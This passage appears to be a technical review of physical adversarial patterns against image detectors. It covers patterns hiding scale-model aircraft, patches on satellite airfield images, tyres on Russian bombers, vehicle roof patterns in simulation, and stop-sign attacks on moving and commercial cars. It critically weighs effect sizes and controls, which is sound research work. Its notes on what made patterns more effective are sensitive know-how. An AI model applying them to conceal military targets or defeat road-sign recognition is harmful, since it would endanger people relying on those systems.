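The attacks ranked in almost the opposite order when printed. In the digital tests, the patch beside the aircraft was the most effective of the three against YOLOv5n. The printed patch had little effect, while the printed pattern around the aircraft hid all 18 scale models. Ten of the 20 detectors found none of the aircraft surrounded by the pattern.

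The change of position probably explains part of this, since the printed pattern surrounded the aircraft and the digital version lay next to it. But size and position alone are not enough to explain it, because Lian and colleagues also printed the benchmark's patches at the same size and in the same place, and the example pictures show almost no change in the detections. That is a useful control, although a plain sheet or random noise would have been better.

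The pattern computed against YOLOv5n also transferred well to other detectors. It hid every scale model from seven of them, but a medium-sized YOLOv5 still had an average confidence of 0.39. The pattern computed against YOLOv2 hardly transferred to most of the stronger detectors. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector provides too little information for computing an effective pattern.

Average confidence obscures how many aircraft a detector missed. The highest average for any detector facing its own pattern was 0.44, which could mean that it reported all 18 aircraft with weak scores, or that it reported eight with near certainty and missed ten. At a working threshold of 0.5, the attack would have concealed all 18 aircraft in the first case but only ten in the second.

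The sample of 18 models is also small. Even if the models were independent trials, detecting none would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to 15 per cent. They were not fully independent, because they shared a printer, a camera and a set of detectors. Lian and colleagues also tried different lighting and viewing angles, and report that no surrounded aircraft scored above 0.2. They do not give the camera's distance or the number of separate scenes, and they describe no camera movement.

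### When a model is a fair substitute

A scale model can span as many pixels in an image as a real aircraft. The number of pixels across an object is fL/h, so dividing both the length L and the height h by 400 changes nothing. An airliner 36 metres across becomes a model 9 centimetres across, and a camera 1 metre above the model records as many pixels across it as the same camera 400 metres above the airliner. For the virtual camera described earlier, that is 64 pixels. Detectors trained on real aircraft must also recognise the models, and they did in Lian and colleagues' tests, where each of the 20 detectors had an average confidence between 0.71 and 1.00 on models without a pattern.

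Tests on scale models do not reproduce the loss of contrast through hundreds of metres of air, however. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 2 per cent of an object's contrast remains. By the fog formula given earlier, when visibility is 5 kilometres, 400 metres of air removes about 27 per cent of the contrast, while one metre of air in a laboratory removes practically none. Woo and Lee list distance, changes of scale and viewpoint, lighting and weather among the reasons printed attacks are harder from the air than on the ground, and a tabletop test reproduces only some of these.

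A fixed camera also omits motion blur, and rotation can cause more of it than flight does. At 400 metres, flight at 15 metres per second smears the image by only 0.4 pixels in 1/60 of a second. Rotation at 10 degrees per second smears it by 2.1 pixels in the same time, regardless of height. Experimenters could reproduce the flight blur by sliding the camera over the models at 3.75 centimetres per second, and the rotation blur by turning the camera at the real rate.

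The largest omission from the scale-model tests may be the full-size surface. The pattern around a 9-centimetre model fits on one sheet of office paper. Around the real airliner, it would cover up to 1,300 square metres of ground, less the area under the aircraft. People would have to assemble it from many strips, keep it flat in the wind and park the aircraft in the right place on it. Joints, folds, dirt and glare would alter the pattern. A result on models therefore shows that a pattern can survive printing and photography at a realistic number of pixels, but not whether anyone could build it at full size.

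Shrestha and colleagues' roof patterns never succeeded on die-cast cars, but those patterns were much smaller relative to the object than a sheet that surrounds a whole aircraft.

### MAR20 and newer detectors

More recent studies mostly use MAR20, a collection of 3,842 Google Earth images of 60 military airfields, with 22,341 labelled aircraft of 20 types. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026) uses this collection to compute patches against YOLOv8. The patches lower the objectness score and also disrupt the detector's estimates of position and class, to produce both false alarms and missed aircraft. The average attack success rate was 78.86 per cent, far higher than with random noise. Patches computed against one size of YOLOv8 had an average success rate above 65 per cent against other sizes.

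This is again transfer between detectors of the same family. The images were also not taken from low altitude, despite the paper's title, so the result is weak evidence about a drone's camera, whose view of an aircraft changes quickly in size and angle as the drone approaches.

*Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) replaces one large patch with several small ones, which would be easier to fit on an irregular aircraft. With three patches covering 9 per cent of the box in total, YOLOv8 missed 85.3 per cent of the aircraft in MAR20. With a single patch of the same area, computed by the benchmark's method, it missed 74.6 per cent. These rates include aircraft that the detector would have missed anyway, so they are not directly comparable with the 78.86 per cent.

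The position of the patches mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison at the same total area, small patches in random places succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time, against 82.3 per cent for one large patch. Placing the small patches where the detector was most sensitive raised their success rate to 88.2 per cent. The effect of position may explain why Adhikari and colleagues gained nothing from a second patch.

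The success rate in this study also depends heavily on the score threshold. YOLOv8 missed 85.3 per cent of the aircraft at a threshold of 0.4, but its mAP, which covers all thresholds, was 0.404. Average precision cannot exceed the share of objects that a detector finds at its lowest threshold, so YOLOv8 must still have drawn correct boxes around roughly 40 per cent of the aircraft or more, most of them with scores below 0.4. An operator who suspected an attack could recover some of these by lowering the threshold.

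The newest detector in these aircraft studies is YOLOv8, which appeared in 2023. The benchmark found large differences between older and newer models, so the success rates may not hold for later detectors.

### Tyres on parked bombers

In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels air base with car tyres laid over its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft, and that the base also had bomber silhouettes painted on the ground. The War Zone favoured the explanation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images of their targets, though some observers thought the tyres were a physical shield against drones.

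The argument rests largely on timing. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, drones had attacked the base before any tyres were seen there, and the tyres appeared at about the time Ukraine began using a version of its Neptune missile against land targets. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained the tyres.

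The nearest thing to an official statement came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military command for the Middle East. *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a transcript published by the Washington think tank CSIS, records Moore saying at a public discussion in September 2024 that, with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In that passage Moore was giving a general example of how easily vision models fail, and did not name Russia or give detection rates, though The War Zone treated the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose.

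Moore's claim about the effect is plausible. The closest comparison to the tyres is the random noise in Adhikari and colleagues' tests, because nobody computed the tyres' pattern against a model, as they would for an adversarial patch. Noise covering 1 per cent of the box lowered YOLOv2's average precision by 6 points, and noise covering 4 per cent lowered it by 48. Rows of tyres along both wings of a bomber could easily cover more than 4 per cent. However, the missile seekers that The War Zone describes use infrared images and may not contain a neural network, so tests on colour photographs cannot show whether tyres would protect an aircraft from them.

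Moore's main concern was how quickly users could retrain a model. If retraining takes six months, the other side can switch from tyres to something else the next day. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas makes a similar point about the bold stripes that Russian forces have painted on vehicles. The stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images the model was trained on, but Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only until someone retrains the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

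## Vehicles: tests in rendered scenes with known camera positions

When a drone photographs a car on two flights, one with a pattern on the roof and one without, the sun moves, the wind shifts the drone and the camera's exposure changes in between. Any of these changes can determine whether a detector finds the car. Rendering avoids this problem because the software can draw exactly the same view with and without the pattern.

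In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than forty methods of attacking detectors with real objects and found that most experimenters had compared them under unmatched conditions. In some published comparisons, the camera angles and shadows visibly differ. Their benchmark uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to make matched sets of images in which the object is clean, covered in random noise or covered in an adversarial pattern. It covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, with 7,200 images per attack spread over ten kinds of weather, eight directions, five distances and two camera angles. A forerunner, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023), covered three attacks and three detectors.

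The strongest attacks on vehicles cut recall by more than 70 per cent, while others cut it by less than 20. Most attacks failed against the newest detectors. They also did worse than originally reported, but improved when Lian and colleagues left out bad weather, night and long distances, so much of the reported success depended on easy conditions. The benchmark measures success relative to clean images rather than noisy ones, so its figures include the effect of covering the car with anything.

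### Pasted patterns and drawn patterns

In many rendered tests, the renderer draws a plain green panel on the object, and other software pastes the pattern over it afterwards. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error of a couple of pixels in locating the panel can change the pattern's appearance from frame to frame, whereas a real pattern would stay the same. The pasted pattern also doesn't reflect the light and shadow in the scene. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an attack that fails once the renderer draws the pattern itself. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, scored only pasted patterns, and instead uses patterns drawn in the simulator.

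In the most detailed rendered study of drone views, Shrestha and colleagues also paste their patterns onto the frames. Because the camera's position is known exactly, their software can calculate where the roof is in each frame instead of searching for a panel. They also randomly vary the pattern's ink, shine and lighting to imitate printing. The light on the pattern is therefore plausible, but may not match the light on the car.

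### A roof pattern seen from 19 to 63 metres

Shrestha and colleagues used ten vehicles: six cars of various shapes, two pickups, a box truck and the cab of another truck. They computed each 2-metre-square pattern on images of seven vehicles and tested it on the other three. The test set has 2,534 images, taken from heights of 19 to 63 metres and at angles of 0 to 70 degrees from vertical. They excluded vehicles that appeared too small or too hidden for a pattern to be visible.

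They tested eleven models: six ordinary segmentation models, one segmentation model that takes a written description of what to look for, and four detectors. The attackers had full access to one small segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet, and computed each pattern to fool both at once. The patterns had to transfer to the other nine models to fool them.

A segmentation model counts as finding a vehicle if the area it labels has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the vehicle's true area. The table shows how often SegFormer-B0 missed a vehicle once the pattern was added, counting only vehicles it had found without the pattern. The rows for height include only views from nearly overhead, so that changes in angle do not affect them.

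| Views | Images in which the model found the vehicle | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near overhead, 19–30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| Near overhead, 30–40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| Near overhead, 40–50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| Near overhead, 50–63 m | 55 | 3.6% |
| All heights, 0–10° from vertical | 357 | 28.9% |
| All heights, 10–20° | 217 | 22.6% |
| All heights, 20–30° | 192 | 17.2% |
| All heights, 30–40° | 394 | 7.4% |
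| All heights, 40–50° | 328 | 4.0% |
| All heights, 50–60° | 228 | 0.9% |
| All heights, 60–70° | 80 | 0.0% |

The pattern hid 47 of 68 vehicles at the lowest camera heights and 2 of 55 at the highest. Shrestha and colleagues consider this consistent with the band limit, the loss of fine detail as each pixel covers more of the roof. But they had already removed detail too fine to see from 40 metres when they computed the pattern. Lost detail should therefore matter little below that height, yet the share of vehicles hidden falls most there. The vehicle's smaller size in the image may matter more, as it seemed to in the recorded images of EVD4UAV.

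The fall with angle also has several possible causes. In a slanted view the roof is foreshortened and farther from the camera, and Shrestha and colleagues computed the pattern only on views within 8 degrees of vertical. An attacker who expected slanted views could include them in the computation, so the zero beyond 60 degrees does not necessarily apply to other roof patterns.

The time of day mattered less, with success rates of 17.4 per cent in the morning, 11.8 at midday and 10.8 in the evening. The scenes had only clear weather and no motion blur, so the study didn't test how haze or a shaking camera would change these rates.

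The choice of test vehicles is a more serious limit. All three were trucks (the box truck and the two pickups), so the results include no ordinary car. The box truck supplied nearly half of the test images, and SegFormer-B0 tended to miss part of its large, featureless body. Putting almost anything on the roof helped. A plain grey square improved the overlap in 96 per cent of the images in which the model had found the truck. The adversarial pattern also improved the overlap on average, so most of the attack's successes presumably came from the two pickups.

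Pictures of the same truck are not independent trials, so Shrestha and colleagues calculate their margins of error by repeatedly drawing three vehicles at random from their set of three, with repeats allowed. One draw in nine picks the same vehicle three times, so a 95 per cent interval can exclude zero only if the effect appears on each vehicle separately. The 69.1 per cent is the least certain figure in the table because the vehicles differed most at the lowest heights, where the attack was strongest.

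### Subtracting the effect of an ordinary object

For each test, Shrestha and colleagues also pasted an ordinary cargo marking of the same size onto the same vehicles as a control. Subtracting the marking's failure rate from the pattern's gives the net attack success, which excludes failures that covering the roof with the marking would also have caused. RetinaNet, for example, lost 5.1 per cent of vehicles with the pattern and 3.4 per cent with the marking, a net figure of 1.7 percentage points. About two-thirds of its failures with the pattern would have happened with the ordinary marking.

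The table gives the results for a pattern limited to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Model | With the pattern | With the ordinary marking | Net, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Segmentation** | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 (full access) | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8 |
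| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a parked car" | 42.1% | 37.0% | 5.1 |
| **Detection** | | | |
| RetinaNet (full access) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |

A second pattern, with a wider choice of colours, did slightly better against the detectors. Its raw rates were 3.2 to 6.8 per cent, and its highest net figure was 2.6 points, on YOLOv8n. Shrestha and colleagues write that the ordinary object accounts for half to nine-tenths of the detectors' failures. Their figures support this for three of the four detectors, but give only a little over a third for Faster R-CNN.

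The detectors also showed no clear trend with height or angle. At about 15 degrees from vertical, RetinaNet lost 3.2 per cent of vehicles with the pattern and 2.6 per cent with the marking. At 65 degrees it lost 5.5 and 5.4 per cent. The steep decline in the pattern's effect with height therefore applies to segmentation. It is not evidence that climbing protects a detector, because the pattern had almost no effect on these detectors.

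The few losses were narrow. In the examples shown for RetinaNet, the best remaining score on each lost vehicle was between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, RetinaNet would still have detected all of these vehicles.

Two of the large segmentation figures are less serious than they look. With no pattern applied, DeepLabv3-R101 found only 678 of the 2,534 vehicles, so its 59.6 points apply to about a quarter of the test set. CLIPSeg, which takes written descriptions, lost about a third of the vehicles it had found when they carried only a cargo marking. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", it found none well enough for an attack to be possible.

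The pattern's net success again depends on the choice of control. On SegFormer-B0, the cargo marking caused almost no failures, but a grey square of the same size caused failures 8.2 per cent of the time. The pattern's net success is 12.7 percentage points when measured against the marking, but 4.5 when measured against the square. The study reports failure rates by height for the cargo marking, which stay near zero, but not for the grey square. A plain square might therefore have produced some of the 69.1 per cent success from low altitude.

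### Why these detectors were hard to fool

These results do not show that detectors are safe from roof patterns. Shrestha and colleagues had trained the detectors further on images from the same rendered city, and in the tests on recorded images, ordinary coverings also disturbed detectors least when they had been trained on closely matching pictures. The researchers also limited the pattern to a few printable colours and broad shapes, kept it close to a plausible cargo marking, and required it to fool a segmentation model at the same time. On SegFormer-B0, adding all the limits on appearance and detail to a smaller pattern cut its raw success from 4.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In EVD4UAV, Sun and colleagues computed a patch against YOLOv8 alone, without such limits, and it harmed that detector far more.

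Limiting the patterns to printable colours does not explain the weak results. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed versions were on average 46 per cent less vivid than the originals. They then compared patterns made with the printer's measured colours against otherwise identical patterns made with an evenly spaced set of screen colours, computing each kind three times. The printable patterns were clearly better on three of the six ordinary segmentation models, and clearly worse on CLIPSeg and two detectors. Tests of eleven more patterns ruled out muted colours and a smaller number of colours as explanations. The particular hues mattered more than either, but the reason is still unknown.

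Covering the whole car is much more effective. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, wrapped a car in a computed texture in the CARLA simulator and viewed it from 5 to 15 metres. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, an older model trained on everyday photographs. With the camera at ground level, average precision fell from 97.6 per cent with normal paint to 12.5 per cent with the texture. With the camera 45 degrees above the horizontal, it fell from 85.4 per cent to zero.

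They attribute the texture's better results from above to the tyres, which it cannot cover and which disappear from view as the camera rises. That is plausible, but the detector also gets worse from above, scoring only 45.3 per cent on the car in normal paint at 60 degrees above the horizontal. The comparison includes no random texture, so it cannot show how much of the loss any unusual paintwork would have caused.

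Phute and colleagues include that control, and they use the renderer to draw the texture and move the camera. They put several textures on an electric Audi and ran DETR, a transformer detector, on the frames. Three (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) come from earlier work and were made to fool other detectors. The fourth is their own, computed against DETR for one fixed, raised view at noon. The table gives the average precision for the car in that view and along a flyover, with the camera roughly 6 to 30 metres away.

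| Texture on the car | Fixed raised view | Flyover |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Computed against DETR | 0.00 | 0.78 |

In the fixed view, two textures hid the car completely and random noise had no effect. In the flyover, no texture hid the car reliably, and random noise harmed detection more than three of the four computed textures did. A test from one fixed viewpoint would have badly overstated the effectiveness of the texture made for DETR.

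Phute and colleagues report that their texture hid the car from the fixed viewpoint in all nine weather and lighting conditions. But the same control, random noise, also lowered the score to 0.10 or less in five of them, including night and the heaviest rain and fog, although the detector easily found the car in normal paint. In those five conditions, almost any odd texture would have looked like a successful attack.

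The flyover was also the hardest to attack in a broader sample of ten kinds of object and three detectors. Textures computed for each situation succeeded in 20 per cent of flyovers and 78 per cent of fixed raised views. The sample had at most 20 cases for each camera path and only eight involving a car, so these percentages are rough.

### One pattern for one picture, or for every picture

Over the full test set in the rendered study, the printable pattern removed 11.1 per cent of the vehicle's visible pixels from SegFormer-B0's output beneath the pattern itself, and only 1.9 per cent elsewhere on the vehicle. None of the study's patterns had an effect as large as those often pictured in papers on adversarial patches, where a small patch makes a whole vehicle disappear from a model's output.

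To find out why, Shrestha and colleagues took 24 overhead images of the two pickups and computed a separate pattern for each image. They compared these with universal patterns, which have to work on every vehicle from every position. They made both kinds with and without the limits that keep a pattern printable.

| Pattern | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost under the pattern | Vehicle pixels lost elsewhere |
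|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, unlimited | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One per image, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One per image, unlimited | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

A pattern made for one image could erase nearly all of the pickup, including the parts it did not touch, whereas a universal pattern mostly erased only what it covered. The universal patterns were weaker because each had to work on many vehicles, heights and positions at once. Unfamiliar vehicles do not explain the weakness, because even on the images used to compute it, an unlimited universal pattern removed only 3.3 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the pattern, compared with 2.2 per cent on the held-out vehicles.

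The patterns made for one image aren't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to know in advance exactly what picture the drone would take, then print a new pattern for the next frame. They show only what the model's weaknesses would allow in the attacker's best case. A published picture of a vehicle the model missed is therefore hard to judge unless the paper states whether the pattern was computed for that picture alone. The test covers only one model and two vehicles, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

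A low success rate from a single search for an adversarial pattern is weak evidence that a model is robust. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a pattern directly against UPerNet-Swin-T, it succeeded in 0.5 per cent of cases, barely more than the cargo marking. They found that the search had gone wrong, and after they repaired it the success rate rose to 5.9 per cent.

### The same pattern in print

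To test the pattern outside the simulator, Shrestha and colleagues printed it at a reduced size and stuck it on two die-cast vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the pattern from the same position, seconds apart, so that conditions matched about as closely as is possible with a real camera. They took 24 pairs of photographs, indoors and on a driveway, all from nearly overhead. They then used the vehicle's size in each photograph to calculate the camera height at which a full-size vehicle would look equally large.

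In 21 of the pairs, that height fell within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the pattern and in all 21 with it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 21 trials, the bound is 13.3 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with the 12.1 per cent rate in their simulation. The bound does not exclude that rate, at which 21 trials would produce no successes about one time in fifteen.

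The bound is probably too low, because the 21 pairs come from seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are likely to succeed or fail together. If only the seven positions count as independent trials, the bound rises to 35 per cent. The 12.1 per cent is also hard to use as a comparison, because the paper does not name the model behind it and none of the four detectors reached a rate that high at any angle in the simulation. RetinaNet's overall rate there was 5.1 per cent, and at that rate 21 trials would produce no successes about one time in three.

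The pattern succeeded once, when the vehicle's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36 in a photograph equivalent to a height below the simulated range. This was one of two usable pairs at that distance, and the test had no printed control, so the covering itself, rather than the pattern, may have caused the drop. Across the 21 pairs in range, the average score fell by 0.024, almost entirely because of one camera position.

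In simulation, the pattern had worked best on segmentation models, but Shrestha and colleagues report no printed success rate for segmentation because the model they ran on the photographs found the bare die-cast vehicle in only 5 of the 24. The large simulated effects therefore remain unchecked in print, and the printed test used a detector on which the simulated pattern had barely worked. Hartnett and colleagues, and Woo and Lee, also found patterns less effective in print, which makes a real gap between simulation and print more likely. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly a hundred usable pairs to tell a true rate of 12.1 per cent from zero.

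## Tests from moving road vehicles

Platform motion became a research question in July 2017, in a dispute about adversarial patterns on stop signs. Earlier experimenters had mostly photographed printed patterns from one short distance. A car driving towards a sign sees it from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this alone might make such patterns harmless to self-driving cars.

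### The dispute over stop signs

Lu and colleagues computed patterns to stop the detector YOLO from finding stop signs, fitting each pattern to a single photograph. They printed 100 signs on A4 paper, unaltered and with patterns from three standard methods, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 per cent of the unaltered prints and 29 per cent of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 and 27 per cent. The patterns made almost no difference at 1.5 metres, but YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent.

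Adversarial patterns don't always weaken with distance. Lu and colleagues computed some coarser patterns against a sign classifier. When they used one method to alter the signs, the detector YOLO found 47 per cent of them at 0.5 metres but only 7 per cent at 1.5 metres.

Lu and colleagues then attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards it several times, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and otherwise did about as well as with unaltered prints. The researchers concluded that an adversarial pattern works only over a narrow range of distances, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still detect the sign. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most views.

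OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one by 0.2 per cent let a classifier recognise the cat in it again. He solved this by computing the pattern over many sizes. In an early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a cat as an oil filter at any magnification from one to five. A pattern computed for one size worked only at that size, and one computed for five fixed sizes failed at sizes between them. A pattern computed over random sizes, a method called expectation over transformation, worked throughout the range. This undermined the claim about narrow ranges, but the target was a classifier and the tests did not involve a moving vehicle.

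Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, filmed stop signs with a phone in a car, starting about 76 metres away and driving at up to 32 kilometres per hour. They cropped the sign out of every tenth frame by hand and gave the crops to a classifier. It classified a stop sign covered with a printed poster as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign in every sampled frame, and a real stop sign with black and white stickers as the same speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of sampled frames. It classified the unaltered sign correctly every time.

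Lu and colleagues replied that two standard detectors found the altered signs in the same footage, and attributed the difference to the neat cropping. However, when Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images loosely at random, the stickers still produced the intended wrong label 70 per cent of the time on one classifier and 60 per cent on another. Inexact cropping is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The stickers were also made for those classifiers, so running YOLO on the footage tested whether the attack transferred to another model as well as whether it worked on a detector.

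In December 2017 Lu and colleagues made signs that did fool a detector. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of them to compute three patterns meant to fool Faster R-CNN. When they pasted the patterns into the videos, the detector found the sign in only 12 of 260 frames. When they printed the patterns, it found the two milder ones about as often as an ordinary sign nearby, and only the third, most extreme pattern made much difference. The table adds up their counts for the third pattern over two backgrounds and two levels of brightness.

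| Distance | Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the altered sign | Frames in which it found the ordinary sign |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

The pattern mostly delayed detection. Its effect may have been larger than the table indicates, because the ordinary sign was two-thirds as wide as the altered one and so harder to see from a distance. The result also varied with the scene. With a bright print against trees, the detector found the altered sign in 1 of 35 frames, and in none of the seven taken at close range.

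A few months later, *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) tested signs altered with three different patterns. For each pattern, the researchers stood the altered sign beside a real one in a car park, filmed both while driving towards them from about 60 metres away at 8 to 24 kilometres per hour, and ran Faster R-CNN on every frame. Across the three videos, the detector recognised the real sign in all 1,217 frames and the altered sign in only one. The patterns were conspicuous but left the white lettering intact, so a person could still read the sign.

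Motion therefore does not protect a detector from an attacker who has full access to it. Attacks were much weaker against detectors the attacker could not access. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of the pattern that had worked best on the road, and each detected a stop sign in at least 12. Eykholt and colleagues later made stickers to hide a sign from the detector YOLO v2. It missed the sign in 146 of 230 outdoor frames, but Faster R-CNN missed it in only 47 of 249. The outdoor videos also began 9 metres from the sign, by which point a driver should already be braking.

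### A target that grows

An object's apparent size changes far more as a road vehicle approaches it than in most flights over a target. In the virtual camera used earlier, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide spans 7 pixels from 76 metres away and 108 pixels from 5 metres. The back of a car grows from 17 pixels to 256 over the same distance. For a drone flying level at 40 metres, a car seen at 60 degrees from vertical is only twice as far away as one directly below, so its width in the image only doubles by the time the drone is overhead. The number of frames differs less, because a driver at 48 kilometres per hour covers the 76 metres in 5.7 seconds, while the drone, at 15 metres per second, can keep a parked car in view for up to 4.8 seconds.

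A sign looks larger to the camera as the vehicle approaches, so one pattern may not work at every distance. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made fake signs with one pattern inside another, one for long distances and the other for short. They tested their attacks at distances from 1 to 25 metres. With full access to the detectors, their patterns for hiding an object succeeded outdoors more than 60 per cent of the time against YOLOv3 and more than 78 per cent against Faster R-CNN.

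The sign also grows unevenly in the image. When the vehicle travels at a steady 48 kilometres per hour, the sign takes 2.8 seconds to grow from 7 pixels to 14, but less than 0.4 seconds to grow from 54 to 108, so it is small in most frames. A success rate averaged over all frames therefore mainly reflects distant views, in which detectors struggle even with ordinary signs.

### From missed frames to a missed object

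A driving system's tracker links detections in successive frames and keeps an object on its list for a limited time after the detector loses it. The limit is typically about 3 seconds, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

Suppose a car approaches a sign at 48 kilometres per hour and films it for 5 seconds at 30 frames a second, which gives 150 frames. The tracker accepts a sign after three detections in a row and drops it after 3 seconds without one. If the detector misses the sign in 60 per cent of frames over ten such approaches, whether the tracker accepts the sign and keeps it depends on which frames were missed.

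| Where the misses fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| At random | The tracker accepts the sign after 24 frames on average, or 0.8 seconds |
| In the first 90 frames of each approach | The tracker accepts the sign about 25 metres away |
| In the last 90 frames of each approach | The tracker accepts the sign at once, and drops it as the car arrives |
| In every frame of six approaches | The car never registers the sign on those six approaches |

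If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 150 frames would be 0.6¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³³. The last row of the table has the same average but a failure rate of 60 per cent. Real misses come in runs because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and share the same print, light and background, so multiplying their probabilities makes failure look less likely than it is.

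Whether the system recognises the sign also depends on the tracker's rule. If misses are random, the three-in-a-row rule accepts the sign quickly, but the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed would usually reject it, because the detector detects the sign in only 40 per cent of frames. A more lenient rule makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to plant a false one.

Wang and colleagues put numbers on this difference. They divide the approach into stretches just long enough for a car to register a sign. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed in every stretch, so they multiply the success rates:

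S = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

A fake sign needs to succeed in only one stretch. If the success rate is 50 per cent in each of five stretches, faking a sign succeeds 97 per cent of the time, while hiding one, which must work in all five, succeeds 3 per cent of the time.

They applied the formula to a stop sign printed with a pattern that was made using Eykholt and colleagues' method and full access to the detector. The pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8 per cent. Against a system with memory, its average success rate over several speeds and registration times was 6.6 per cent.

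The formula assumes the stretches are independent, and multiplying the rates for six 5-metre stretches gives 0.7 per cent. If the sign instead stayed hidden on the same approaches at every distance, the result would be 10 per cent, the rate for the worst stretch. Both figures are far below 56.8 per cent, so the conclusion holds even though the exact value is doubtful.

### Sign recognition in commercial cars

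*ShapeShifter* and the earlier drive-by tests used freely available models, not the software in commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to report a successful attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving. Wang and colleagues then tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They drove four 2023 and 2024 models from popular brands towards stop signs and speed-limit signs at 8 kilometres per hour in a rooftop car park. They rebuilt three published attacks, including those of Eykholt and Zhao, because the code was not public. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they computed the attack patterns on two public detectors and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars' systems.

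The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, with three runs each. In 28 of them the car displayed the right sign every time. In the other two it never did, so the attacks had an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer in the original papers. Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. In each case, using the other detector to compute the pattern cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero.

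Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason the attacks failed. They showed each of four parked cars a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the cars still acted on the sign, so they had stored its location for far longer than an ordinary tracker would. But the results do not fit this explanation well. The one car that did not retain the sign resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that an attack fooled had retained it. A mismatch between the public detectors and the cars' own software may explain more of the failures.

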